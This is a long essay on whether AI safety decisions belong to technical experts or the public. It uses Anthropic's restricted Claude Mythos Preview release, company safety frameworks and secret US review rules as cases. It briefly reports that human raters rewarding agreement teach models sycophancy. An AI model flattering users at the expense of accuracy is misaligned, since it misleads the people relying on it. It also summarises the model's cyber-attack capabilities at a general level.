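# Public control and technical expertise in AI safety decisions

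## Who makes safety decisions about AI, and what each decision contains

Public control of AI means that people who are not AI specialists have the power to make, limit or veto decisions about how companies build, release and restrict AI systems, not just to give opinions on them. Many of these decisions depend on technical questions that few people can answer. A mistake can leave a system unsafe (its risk of serious harm is above the accepted limit) or unreliable (it fails to do its job accurately and consistently). People therefore disagree about who should decide: those who understand the systems, those who live with the results, or some combination of the two.

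On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to put it on general sale. Anthropic gave the model's hacking ability as the main reason in the system card, the technical report that a developer publishes about a model. It instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. The launch partners in the programme, *Claude Project Glasswing*, included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

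Whoever takes a decision like this has to answer several questions, and they do not all call for the same competence.

| Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Technical knowledge |
| How sure do the tests make us? | Technical knowledge, plus a value judgement about how much doubt to tolerate |
| How much harm is likely? | Technical knowledge, including knowledge of the organisations that attackers would hit |
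| How much risk is acceptable? | A value judgement |
| Who bears the risk? | Both: facts about exposure, and a judgement about fairness |
| Who acts if something goes wrong? | Both: the skill to act, and a settled view of whose duty it is |

### Capability, doubt and likely harm

Technical experts, meaning people whose training or work lets them assess how an AI system behaves and fails, produced many findings about what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it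 for an attack overnight and had a working one in the morning. However, in the version of the Firefox test described in Anthropic's system card, almost every success used the same two bugs, and the set-up left out some of the browser's normal defences.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

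The institute's simulated networks have no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so it could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. The institute first reported that the model could not finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that had tested the model before release, mentions a later result in which the April version finished that one too, again in three of ten attempts.

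Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend (probably between 3 and 13). It was much less sure about the model's ability to find them. Companies in the programme reported a spike in discovered flaws, but they had also started spending far more on looking. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Two months after the decision, well-qualified people could still disagree about the half of the capability claim that concerned finding flaws.

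Anthropic conceded something similar about its wider safety assessment. The model had reached the ceiling on many of the company's objective tests, and staff relied increasingly on subjective judgement. Late in the process, they also found oversights that could have led them to underestimate the model's capabilities. More testing would reduce the doubt, but people would still have to decide how much doubt is too much, and whether the burden of proof should fall on those who want to release a model or those who want to hold it back.

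Likely harm depends on things outside the model. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but the period before that may be tumultuous. When they wrote, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, because people have to check each report, write each fix and get it installed. A lay person, someone without the training to assess AI systems, may know more about these outside factors than an AI researcher. For example, someone who runs a hospital's computers knows how long an update takes to reach the wards, and that delay is a large part of the risk.

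### Acceptable risk, and who carries it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risk, did not require the restriction, as Anthropic noted in a footnote. Anthropic concluded overall that catastrophic risks remained low. The people who decided on the restriction still judged that the danger, though it did not trigger the policy, was too great to impose on everyone else. They may well have been right, but they had no measurement that established this.

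The levels of harm that companies write into their safety policies differ a good deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of twelve developers. Elon Musk's company xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two companies differ on how bad an outcome must be before it counts, and better measurement would not resolve that difference. Every risk threshold involves such a judgement, because it states the level of probability and severity above which a system needs more safeguards or stays unreleased.

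Safety decisions also determine who carries the risk. Anthropic's partners got a head start on repairs, while everyone else had to wait for the results. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* objected that the arrangement concentrates both power and danger in a private company, since thieves now have more reason to steal the model. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off, a judgment Platformer could dispute even if it agreed with him on every test result.

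If an attack came, the work would fall on many people. Anthropic monitors how partners use the model but chose not to block their requests, so that defenders could work freely. Software maintainers have to write the fixes. Ordinary organisations, most of which had no part in the decision, have to install those fixes, keep logs and control access, as the AI Security Institute advised.

### Informing, consulting, sharing power, deciding

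"Involving the public" can mean many different things. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American federal housing programmes, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" to distinguish real participation from imitations of it. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials manage people and call it participation. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people receive information and express their views, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens hold power that officials cannot simply ignore.

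A shorter version with four levels is enough for AI: being informed, being consulted, sharing power, and deciding. Public control starts at sharing power. In the Mythos Preview case, Anthropic informed the public in detail through a system card of more than 240 pages. It consulted specialists, including government testers and the research groups METR and Epoch AI. Its partners received access to the model, which is valuable but gave them no vote on what happens to it.

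Arnstein was an advocate, and her ladder of citizen participation suggests that more citizen power is better. Whether this is true for dangerous technology is disputed. The ladder is useful for identifying who holds power, but not for judging whether they will use it well.

It also leaves out how people form the opinions they bring. Broad participation, through votes, surveys and open comment periods, reaches large numbers of people and records the views they already hold. Deliberation gives a small group time and evidence. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot to mirror a population, and the members hear witnesses, argue with one another and make recommendations. Either form can be binding or advisory, so a national survey may sit higher or lower on Arnstein's ladder than a citizens' assembly.

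In this case, a survey could have asked millions of people whether to release a model that hacks well, but it could not have shown them the evidence, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. An assembly might have heard some of the evidence in confidence. But assemblies commonly need months, and only six weeks passed between the model's first wide use inside Anthropic, on 24 February, and the announcement.

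### Who decides now

AI companies make most of the safety decisions about AI. The developers in Stelling's comparison work under frameworks they wrote themselves, usually based on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a model requires further safeguards. Under Anthropic's current policy, its subject experts write up what a model can do, the company asks for comments internally, and then one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision about risk.

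Other developers have different arrangements, which Stelling and colleagues describe, but none of the bodies involved is accountable to the public. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. At the South Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Amazon refers test results above the threshold to the senior executive for model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Anthropic is the only one of the twelve developers with a clear oversight body outside its board, a trust that receives safety reports and that the company consults on policy changes.

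Companies also interpret their own rules. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a critic's post on the web forum LessWrong, argued that partners had the model well before 7 April and that Anthropic therefore missed its own deadline for publishing a discussion of the risks. That depends on whether giving a model to a few partners counts as "public deployment" under a policy that Anthropic both wrote and applies. Anthropic also decides who gets access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* listed infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers as the next groups to receive it, and by October 2026 *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered three tiers of access for which security teams could apply.

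In this case governments acted as testers. The British institute can examine a model and publish its findings, but it cannot block a release. Some legislators have gone further. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The fine is for breaking the company's own framework, however, so the company still has a great deal of say over what it can be fined for.

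Another, less visible decision is how a model should behave once people are using it. A model constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train that behaviour. A small team at Anthropic wrote the constitution for its Claude models that the company published in January 2026, and Anthropic trained Mythos Preview aiming to match the values in it. Paid crowd workers also have some influence, since they choose between a model's answers and probe it for failures, but they do this as a job and have no share in the decision. Only a few experiments have let members of the public help write the principles.

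### What the frameworks promise the public

Technical training helps least in deciding how much risk is acceptable, so that decision is the natural place to look for a public role. In their December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored each company's framework on 65 criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100%. One criterion is that the framework include a structured process for seeking public input into how much risk the company will tolerate, and state the conditions under which the company must seek input from regulators.

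| Company | Overall score | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
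| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Even Google DeepMind's 10% is slightly too generous, because the company earned it by mentioning research and information from industry forums, neither of which is public input.

These scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company might consult people without writing it down. The assessors also had to use judgement in places, helped to write G42's framework, and graded Anthropic on a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Still, eleven of the twelve scores are zero, which makes it hard to read the companies' commitments more favourably. The assessors did not treat consultation on risk tolerance as central, giving it less than 1% of the weight in the overall score.

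Outsiders would also struggle to check the results. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the findings of independent organisations that test models or check developers' safety claims.

### Three views of who should decide

One view is that technical experts should make AI safety decisions, because mistakes are dangerous and experts are most likely to avoid them. Another is that the public should decide, because it bears the risk and expertise cannot settle how much risk is worth taking. A third is that the public should set goals and limits, and experts should judge whether a given system stays within them.

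Some of this disagreement is moral, about who has a right to decide whatever the outcome, but much of it is factual. The case for expert control is much stronger if specialists broadly agree and can judge independently of the companies that pay many of them. The case for public control depends on whether lay people can learn enough to judge well, whether public control of other risky technologies made them safer or only delayed them, and whether public input can change an AI system without making it less reliable. The case for dividing the work between experts and the public depends on whether questions of fact and value can be separated as neatly in practice as in a table, and on whether the public can tell when experts have overstepped their role.

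## The case for leaving safety decisions to technical experts

Epistocracy, meaning rule by those judged to know most, is an old idea. The political scientist Robert Dahl called a closely related one guardianship: government by a small group with superior knowledge and the will to use it for the public good. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, put the case for guardianship before trying to knock it down. It runs roughly like this:

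1. Some public decisions need knowledge that most people do not have and that nobody could reasonably expect them to get.
2. A few people have that knowledge, or could learn it.
3. Those people are decent enough to use it for everyone's benefit.
4. A wrong decision would be a catastrophe, so a society cannot count on learning from its mistakes.

If all four are true, letting everyone else decide looks reckless. Dahl thought nuclear weapons supported the argument better than almost any other area of policy. Corrupt and brutal governments have long used guardianship as an excuse, but Dahl did not accept this as a reply to the argument, because democratic ideas would look poor too if people judged them by everything done in their name.

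AI fits the first premise well. Anyone deciding whether to release Claude Mythos Preview had to know what the Firefox test left out. Most voters and legislators would not have thought to ask about this, but specialists did, which supports the second premise. The third premise is the weakest, because many AI specialists work for companies that profit from releasing models. The fourth depends on the system, because a developer can correct a chatbot that gives bad travel advice, but nobody can recall the copies of a stolen model.

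### Truth, failure limits and good norms

*Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) reports a different argument for expert control from the French physicist and philosopher Étienne Klein, who holds that science and democracy conflict in three ways. First, researchers establish truths by testing them rather than by agreement. Second, democracy gives every voice the same weight, while science has to give more weight to people who know the subject. Third, the public often misreads the doubt and argument that are normal in research.

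Klein is right about questions of fact. If a model can write a working attack on a power grid, people are in danger even if most of them believe it can't. But safety decisions also require value judgements. Ter-Minassian gives the example of the Covid-19 lockdowns, where epidemiologists' knowledge supposedly had to override public opinion. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but not how many weeks of school a child should lose to prevent them. In most countries, elected governments ordered the lockdowns. Ter-Minassian ultimately recommends combining expert and public judgement.

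Aviation looks like a better model for expert rule because specialists there do more than advise. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of talks between AI companies, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries, cites a US Federal Aviation Administration limit under which failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that limit, a plane that flies 90,000 hours (3,000 a year for 30 years) has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of ever having such a failure.

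Engineers can aim for a number that small because they can measure how often each part fails and combine the results. Suppose two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the plane is lost only if both fail in the same hour. The risk is then 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion per hour. Passengers do not vote on these engineering decisions, and few would want to.

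Several people at the OECD talks doubted that this could be done for AI. The most advanced systems keep changing, there have been few accidents, and the risks of a general-purpose system are hard to estimate. The multiplication is also less safe for AI, since an attacker will look for the one request that gets past every safeguard at once. Some participants answered that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks limits for AI are impossible, but there is still little data for estimating the risks.

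The bigger difficulty for expert rule is that the one-in-a-billion limit, like any risk threshold, rests on a value judgement. Engineering alone can't show that this figure is right and one in a hundred million is wrong, and the summary of the talks warns that a precise figure can hide that judgement. Aviation is good evidence that specialists should apply a limit, but much weaker evidence that they should choose it.

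Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument about the values that developers train into models. They want every model to meet minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where the public prefers something else. Majorities have endorsed discrimination, and people who rate AI answers tend to reward agreement, which teaches models sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy). Kazeev and Phan conclude that the quality of a norm is separate from the legitimacy of the process that produced it.

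I think most people would accept that distinction, but it cuts both ways.

A norm can be good even if the people who wrote it had no right to impose it, just as a fair process can produce a bad one. Kazeev and Phan partly account for this. They want developers to publish the floor with reasons and let the communities it affects challenge it, and they leave a wide range of trade-offs above it to local preference. They also admit that somebody has to choose what counts as success. For example, advice about schooling could aim at higher earnings, more independence or a more cohesive society, and no one can determine by testing which aim to choose.

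### Moral knowledge and the effects of power

Dahl's main reply to guardianship is that technical knowledge does not provide moral knowledge. Nuclear policy involves questions such as which targets are permissible, how much risk of war is acceptable in trying to prevent one, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Weapons specialists have no special training in these questions, and Dahl suspected that their work might dull their moral sense.

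He also thought their practical judgement was less reliable than it looked. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. Arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre of North American air defence had no reliable emergency power supply.

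Dahl concluded that the experts' advantage shrinks until it disappears when probabilities are unknown, as they usually are in real policy. Even when the probabilities are known, the wording of a choice can sway experts. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a flu is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 on average, and most people choose the certain option. When the same choice is worded differently, most people switch, and experts switch as readily as anyone else.

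A defender of expert rule can accept that experts have no special moral knowledge and still argue that they should decide, because the public has none either and experts know more about the facts. Many decisions also do not depend on fine moral differences. OpenAI and xAI set different thresholds for harm, but a model that could clearly kill a million people exceeds both.

This works for extreme cases, but less well for those in between, where a model crosses one company's line and not another's. Experts and the public are also not equally able to judge values, because people know things about their own interests that others overlook. Dahl quotes John Stuart Mill's view that people's interests are secure only when they are able and willing to defend them.

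Dahl also replies that power corrupts. Governments that claimed to be guardians have received distorted information from frightened subordinates, and none has found a good way to choose guardians, train them or remove the bad ones. He answers the fourth premise, that mistakes are too damaging to learn from, by arguing that undemocratic leaders made the worst blunders of the twentieth century.

The strongest defense of expert control is a limited version in which experts decide only AI safety questions, for fixed terms, with published reasons, under a law that the legislature can repeal. Dahl's argument hardly applies to this version, because he says that guardianship means giving up authority permanently, with revolution as the only way to regain it, and that abuse of delegated authority is a separate problem. But if the public can take the power back, it keeps final authority. This defense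 also does not justify the present arrangements at AI companies, since the public never delegated anything to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and cannot dismiss whoever holds the job.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund concedes much more to the experts than Dahl does. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority over everyone else. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it without consent.

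Estlund holds that power over other people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people will dispute any list of people wise enough to rule. Even if they agreed that education helps, the educated might share unidentified biases that do more harm than their education does good.

One answer is that the surgeon is a poor comparison. A patient who refuses an operation mostly risks his own life, while a decision to release a dangerous model puts everyone at risk, including those who objected. Whoever decides, some people will have power over others against their will, because a majority also has power over the minority it outvotes. Estlund can reply that equal votes at least do not require anyone to accept a neighbour as their superior.

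The philosopher Jason Brennan gives another answer. He argues that people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high, so citizens should not suffer from ignorant government, just as a defendant should not go to prison because the jury was ignorant or paid no attention. This is the stronger answer because it makes competence something the public is owed, but it leaves open who is competent to decide how much risk is acceptable. The jury example is also awkward for the case for leaving decisions to experts, since jurors are lay people who listen to experts and then decide.

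A defender can also argue that expertise is easier to recognise in a technical field than in politics generally. This is true of some skills, such as finding browser flaws, where anyone can check whether a claimed expert succeeds. There is no similar check on someone who claims to know how likely AI is to cause a disaster in the next decade.

### Speed and secrecy in 2026

Someone could agree with Dahl and Estlund in principle and still think public control unworkable, because some decisions cannot wait and some evidence cannot be published. Dahl himself worried about this. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) quotes a 1953 essay in which he wrote that secrecy had put decisions about atomic energy into very few hands. He thought atomic energy might belong to a growing class of problems poorly suited to democratic processes.

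The United States government relied on speed and secrecy in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before its release. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the government acted because of the hacking ability of models such as Claude Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would decide which models the framework covered.

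Without waiting for the framework, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable, and then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the administration had approved, as PYMNTS reported. Brennan Center (2026) called the resulting ban on foreign users of Fable 5 chaotic. The government showed it could act quickly, but it is less clear that experts were making the decisions. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approval system "almost vibes-based" and said officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the specialists they needed.

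Officials finished the framework around the start of August and planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published, Semafor reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) complained that Congress, the public and technical experts outside the executive branch had no oversight at all.

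The government released 132 pages in September, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it refused to release any of another 30 records, arguing that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the seven-page framework, a draft order discussing legal authority, and 28 messages naming the "trusted partners" who would get early access to a model.

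There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer who knows the exact tests can train a model to pass them. A foreign government could learn which abilities the tests miss, and a list of partners might help attackers find targets. But these reasons don't justify withholding the framework's legal basis or how long officials may delay a release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classified the testing process and the threshold for coverage but not the framework itself, so keeping the whole framework private was a choice.

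Secrecy also keeps out most of the experts. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reported that the National Cyber Director had told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations. With Mythos Preview, outside specialists could read the published evidence and point out its weaknesses. They can't do that when the process is secret, and the decision is left to officials with security clearances, who may not be the people who understand AI best.

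### What nuclear weapons really require

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for advocates of public control. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* distinguishes between conflicts with democracy that come from the weapons themselves and those that come from governments' strategies. Some of these conflicts have close counterparts in AI.

| Conflict with public control | Where it comes from | Counterpart in AI |
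|---|---|---|
| One person can order a launch | Strategy | One official or executive decides on a release |
| Governments hide plans, costs and accidents | Mostly strategy | Unpublished tests and rules |
| Nobody can stop or reverse a strike in time | The weapons | Nobody can recall copies of a stolen model |
| A war may destroy the institutions that would judge it | The weapons | Only the most extreme disasters |
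| People in other countries bear the risk without a vote | The weapons | Much the same |

Most nuclear decisions allow time for consultation, which weakens the argument that one person should be able to order a launch for the sake of speed. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to consider using nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Only retaliation has to happen in minutes, mainly because the elected leaders might not survive an attack. If they are to give the order, they have to give it at once, with no time to consult anyone. Protecting the weapons is a lesser reason to hurry, since submarines would survive and could fire weeks later. India avoids some of this pressure by planning for delayed retaliation, but the delay makes it less certain that India could retaliate at all.

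Releasing an AI model is more like striking first than retaliating, because there is no incoming missile and the developer can wait. Pressure to hurry comes mostly from competitors, and governments could reduce it by holding all developers to the same rules, although this is difficult across borders. But if criminals are already using a model to break into hospital networks, someone has to cut off their access within minutes, which leaves no time for a public consultation.

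Van Buuren concludes that better policy could not make nuclear weapons democratic, because of their speed, destructiveness and reach across borders. But governments could involve more people in first-use decisions and publish far more than they do. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, by which time voters can hardly hold anyone responsible.

### Limits agreed in advance

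The main reply to the argument from speed is that even if the public cannot act during an emergency, it can agree beforehand who may do what and judge afterwards whether they did it well. In the United States, assigning those powers in advance would probably take a statute. A Just Security article argued that the administration could not lawfully require licences for models without existing legal authority or a new law from Congress.

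A law might let the head of a technical agency halt a release for 14 days without anyone else's approval. A longer halt would need approval from judges or legislators who can see secret evidence, and after 60 days only the full legislature could extend it. The agency would have to publish its reasons within a few months, leaving out details that would help attackers. The automatic expiry of the power matters more than the exact time limits.

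It is less clear whether this works for dangers that nobody foresaw. A law that lists dangers will miss some, just as Anthropic's own policy did not call for restricting Mythos Preview. Limiting officials' powers works better, because legislators don't need to foresee the reason for blocking a model to decide how long an official may block it.

Emergency powers with a vague trigger can be abused, because an official who can act against any serious danger can also act against a company the president dislikes. A short time limit reduces the damage if each renewal is harder to get than the last. Otherwise the emergency can become permanent, as it has with nuclear weapons, where leaders always hold emergency powers because a war could start at any time.

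The law could also treat stopping and releasing a model differently. A halted model can still be released later, but a developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download. That is a reason to let a few experts stop a release quickly and to require wider agreement before an irreversible release. Halting can also do harm, especially if it takes a tool away from defenders while attackers keep theirs, so even a power to halt needs an end date.

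Reviewing a decision afterwards requires a record that reviewers can see and institutions that still function. Access to the record depends on policy, and the refusal of 30 October shows how easily a government can withhold it. The institutions would survive almost any AI accident short of a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. After a catastrophe like that, nobody could hold the experts to account for a mistake or correct it. If a new danger required an irreversible response within the hour, a law made in advance could do little more than name the person who decides.

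## The case for public control

Supporters of public control make three arguments that are easy to confuse. The first, about legitimacy, is that it wrongs people to impose values or risks on them without giving them a say, even if the choice turns out well. The second is that the people a system affects know things that specialists miss. The third is that a large and varied group can judge better than a few experts. These arguments lead to different conclusions. If people have a right to a say, they should have power over the decision, but if they only have useful information, interviewing them well might be enough.

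### Risks and values imposed on others

According to the legitimacy argument, the public can object when a company releases a dangerous model without asking them, however good its testing. Suppose a man stores fireworks in the cellar of a block of flats. Even if he is careful and nothing ever catches fire, the other residents can complain that he put their homes at risk without asking them.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks experts often overlook the public's role in AI decisions. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for society's benefit. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore objected that society appeared in the statement only as a beneficiary, with no part in the decisions.

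In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the case for public control over the rules governing what an AI system does and refuses to do. They separate reasons about outcomes (democratic choices turn out better) from reasons about justice (undemocratic choices wrong people regardless of the outcome).

Both kinds of reason start from moral disagreement. Because reasonable people disagree about which rules are correct, and even about whether correct rules exist, a developer cannot justify a model's rules by proving them correct. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. Supporters of democracy hope to fill it by giving everyone affected a say.

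Steingrüber and Baum think an argument for public control based on its outcomes is possible but unproven. People may know their own interests better than experts do, but supporters of democracy have to explain why voters sometimes seem to act against those interests. They also have to show that public decisions avoid the biases they find in expert ones. If they claim that crowds find the right answers, an opponent can reply that a crowd of experts would find them too.

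The argument from justice looks more promising to them, particularly where it concerns coercion. An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat gives its user no orders, but it does limit what the user can do, and the person who chose its rules is responsible for the limit. To get from there to democracy, a supporter has to establish four things:

1. Developers can coerce people through the rules they give a model.
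2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Experts could neither prevent it nor justify it.

Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all four. A refusal coerces people only if they can't easily go elsewhere. A vegan supermarket, for example, coerces nobody if there is a butcher nearby. Someone who is deeply unsure about morality also has to explain how they can be sure that coercion is wrong. Democratic procedures rest on moral assumptions that some people reject, such as the equality of votes. And what everyone can agree on may be too little to govern an AI system.

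On the fourth claim, experts could prevent coercion by making sure people can always choose between AI systems with different rules. They might also justify their rules with a method for deciding under moral uncertainty. One method multiplies the value of an action under each moral view by the probability that the view is correct, then adds up the results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that buying meat is harmless and worth 1 point to the user, and a 30% chance that it is a serious wrong worth −10. The total is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so under this method the assistant should refuse to help the user buy meat. But the developer also chose the 30% and the −10, and a user who disputes those numbers can still make the same complaint as before.

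Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and favour combining them, with safeguards against AI monopolies. The legitimacy argument is stronger for safety decisions than for the cases they discuss. A user who dislikes one model's refusals can switch to another, but switching chatbots doesn't protect a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack. More choice of models could even make the patient less safe, because an attacker needs only one model from a careless developer.

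The case for public control supports requiring a fair collective decision about a risk, but not the consent of everyone exposed to it. Drivers, factories and airlines all impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and requiring each person's consent would forbid nearly everything. A fair collective decision matters more when a risk is large and hard to escape.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, add that being heard matters whatever the result. Taking people's views seriously treats them as equals, and studies of courts suggest that people care about this even when they lose. The paper also cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Letting people discuss and change the result made the algorithm seem fairer, although 80% of the groups left the result as it was. Explaining how the algorithm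 worked did not make it seem fairer.

This is evidence about what feels fair, not what is fair. A company could exploit the finding by holding listening sessions and then doing what it had already planned. But the groups in the experiment could change the result, so the study supports giving people real power more than just asking for their comments. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge another explanation, that people may have tried the alternatives and seen that the original division was best.

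### What specialists miss

Some hospitals use AI tools to turn recordings of consultations into medical records. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) mentions research that found invented text in such records, including racial commentary, violent language and treatments that never took place. An engineer reading one of these records might notice the violent language but would have no way of knowing that an ordinary-looking treatment was made up, while the patient would know at once.

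This kind of knowledge is mostly relevant to reliability and to how harm reaches people. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, argues that developers should start with the people a system is most likely to harm, because they can point to specific things to change. She is less enthusiastic about panels that represent the whole population. Meta and Stanford University, for example, asked participants in large public forums whether people should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young thinks such projects produce rather abstract answers and may dilute the concerns of those with the most at stake.

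Public control is meant both to represent the public and to draw on the knowledge of the people affected, but these aims can conflict. A random sample of 100 people might include nobody whose benefits an algorithm has stopped. If organisers invite 100 people who have lost benefits, they will learn much more about the algorithm's failures, but the group can't claim to speak for taxpayers or other claimants. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* favours community control because it brings in local knowledge, but also warns that organisers need to think carefully about who takes part and what they are deciding.

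Local knowledge is less useful for the most extreme dangers. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, almost everyone is at risk, but very few people have special knowledge of the danger. Even where affected people have knowledge that specialists need, it doesn't follow that they should have control. For example, a developer could interview patients, fix the records and still make the final decision.

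The best reason to give the public control, rather than only interviewing them, is that a developer can ignore what they say. Suppose fixing the transcription tool would delay a profitable launch by three months. Patients would depend on the company's goodwill to fix it unless they could block the launch. This argument is strongest where the people deciding gain from overlooking a problem, and weaker where an independent regulator has no reason to ignore what patients report.

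### When a crowd beats the experts

Landemore's 2013 book *Democratic Reason* argues that many ordinary people can together make better decisions than a few clever ones. Part of the argument rests on a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

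Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model could break into a well-defended company network. Suppose three independent experts each have a 90% chance of answering correctly. The chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 24.3%. Together these give the majority a 97.2% chance of being right. The same calculation for larger groups gives these results:

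| Independent voters | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 experts | 90% | 97% |
| 101 lay people | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 lay people | 55% | Over 99% |
| 101 lay people | 60% | 98% |
| 101 lay people | 45% | 16% |

Voters who are each only slightly more accurate than a coin toss can outperform the experts by majority vote if there are enough of them. If each is right 55% of the time, about 360 voters are enough to match the three experts. But if each is right only 45% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 1,001 voters would be right less than 1% of the time.

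The reliability of a majority vote depends heavily on whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong, and nobody can assume that they are on technical questions about AI. Helping people understand the question may be more useful than adding voters. Raising 101 people's chance of being right from 55% to 60% improves the majority's accuracy as much as adding roughly 300 more people at 55%.

The independence assumption is an even bigger problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters notoriously violate it. Voters can make the same mistake without talking to one another, because they watched the same broadcast or learned the same wrong idea at school. A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but it doesn't stop the same false report from influencing both people.

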